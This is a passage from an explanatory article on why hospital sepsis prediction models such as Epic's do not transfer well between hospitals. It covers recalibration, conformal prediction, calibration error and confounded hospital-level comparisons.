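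Recalibration with a positive b keeps every patient in the same order, so the AUC stays the same. It could correct the probabilities of a model with an AUC of 0.63, but the model would still rank the same patients in the wrong order. To improve the ranking, a hospital has to change the weights or the features, which usually requires many more local cases than estimating a and b.

Shukla and colleagues tested a different kind of correction, called conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible outcomes rather than a single answer. The method adjusts the sets so that, for example, 90% of them contain the true outcome. When they made this adjustment on the training studies, the gene model's sets contained the true outcome only 56% of the time in the new study. The figure came close to 90% when they used labelled patients from the new study instead. However, a model that can barely rank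 patients must often give a set containing both survival and death to reach 90%, and such a set is always correct but doesn't help a doctor much.

Retraining a model on local data doesn't guarantee calibrated scores either. The hospital group Mass General Brigham had trained the model on its own patients, but a score of 60 still did not mean a 60% risk. After the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, the average calibration error for Sepsis-3 was 0.05. That is large given that only 2.9% of the encounters involved sepsis. Predicting a 2.9% risk for everyone would have produced no calibration error.

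### Why differences between hospitals are hard to explain

Hospitals differ in many ways at once, whereas an engineer can change one thing at a time in a simulator. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of the model's first version in nine hospitals, with more than 800,000 encounters. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. These three factors tend to occur together, and nine hospitals are too few to separate their effects. The large number of encounters doesn't help, because the comparison is between hospitals.

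Hospitals also differ in how quickly they produce laboratory results. The second version's predictions are unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria before then. This removed 30.1% of the sepsis cases in Michigan and 9.8% at Emory. A hospital that draws and processes blood more slowly could therefore get less use out of the same model, even if its patients were identical to those elsewhere.

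Comparisons within a hospital give clearer evidence about causes. Kamran and colleagues changed only the cut-off time, and Dutta and colleagues changed only the definition of sepsis, so the patients' recorded scores stayed the same in both studies. A similar test could show whether boosted trees or local data produced the second version's improvement. Several new hospitals would run four models on the same patients without showing clinicians the scores. The models would be a logistic regression and a boosted-tree model, each with and without local training. All four would need the same features and the same definition of sepsis.
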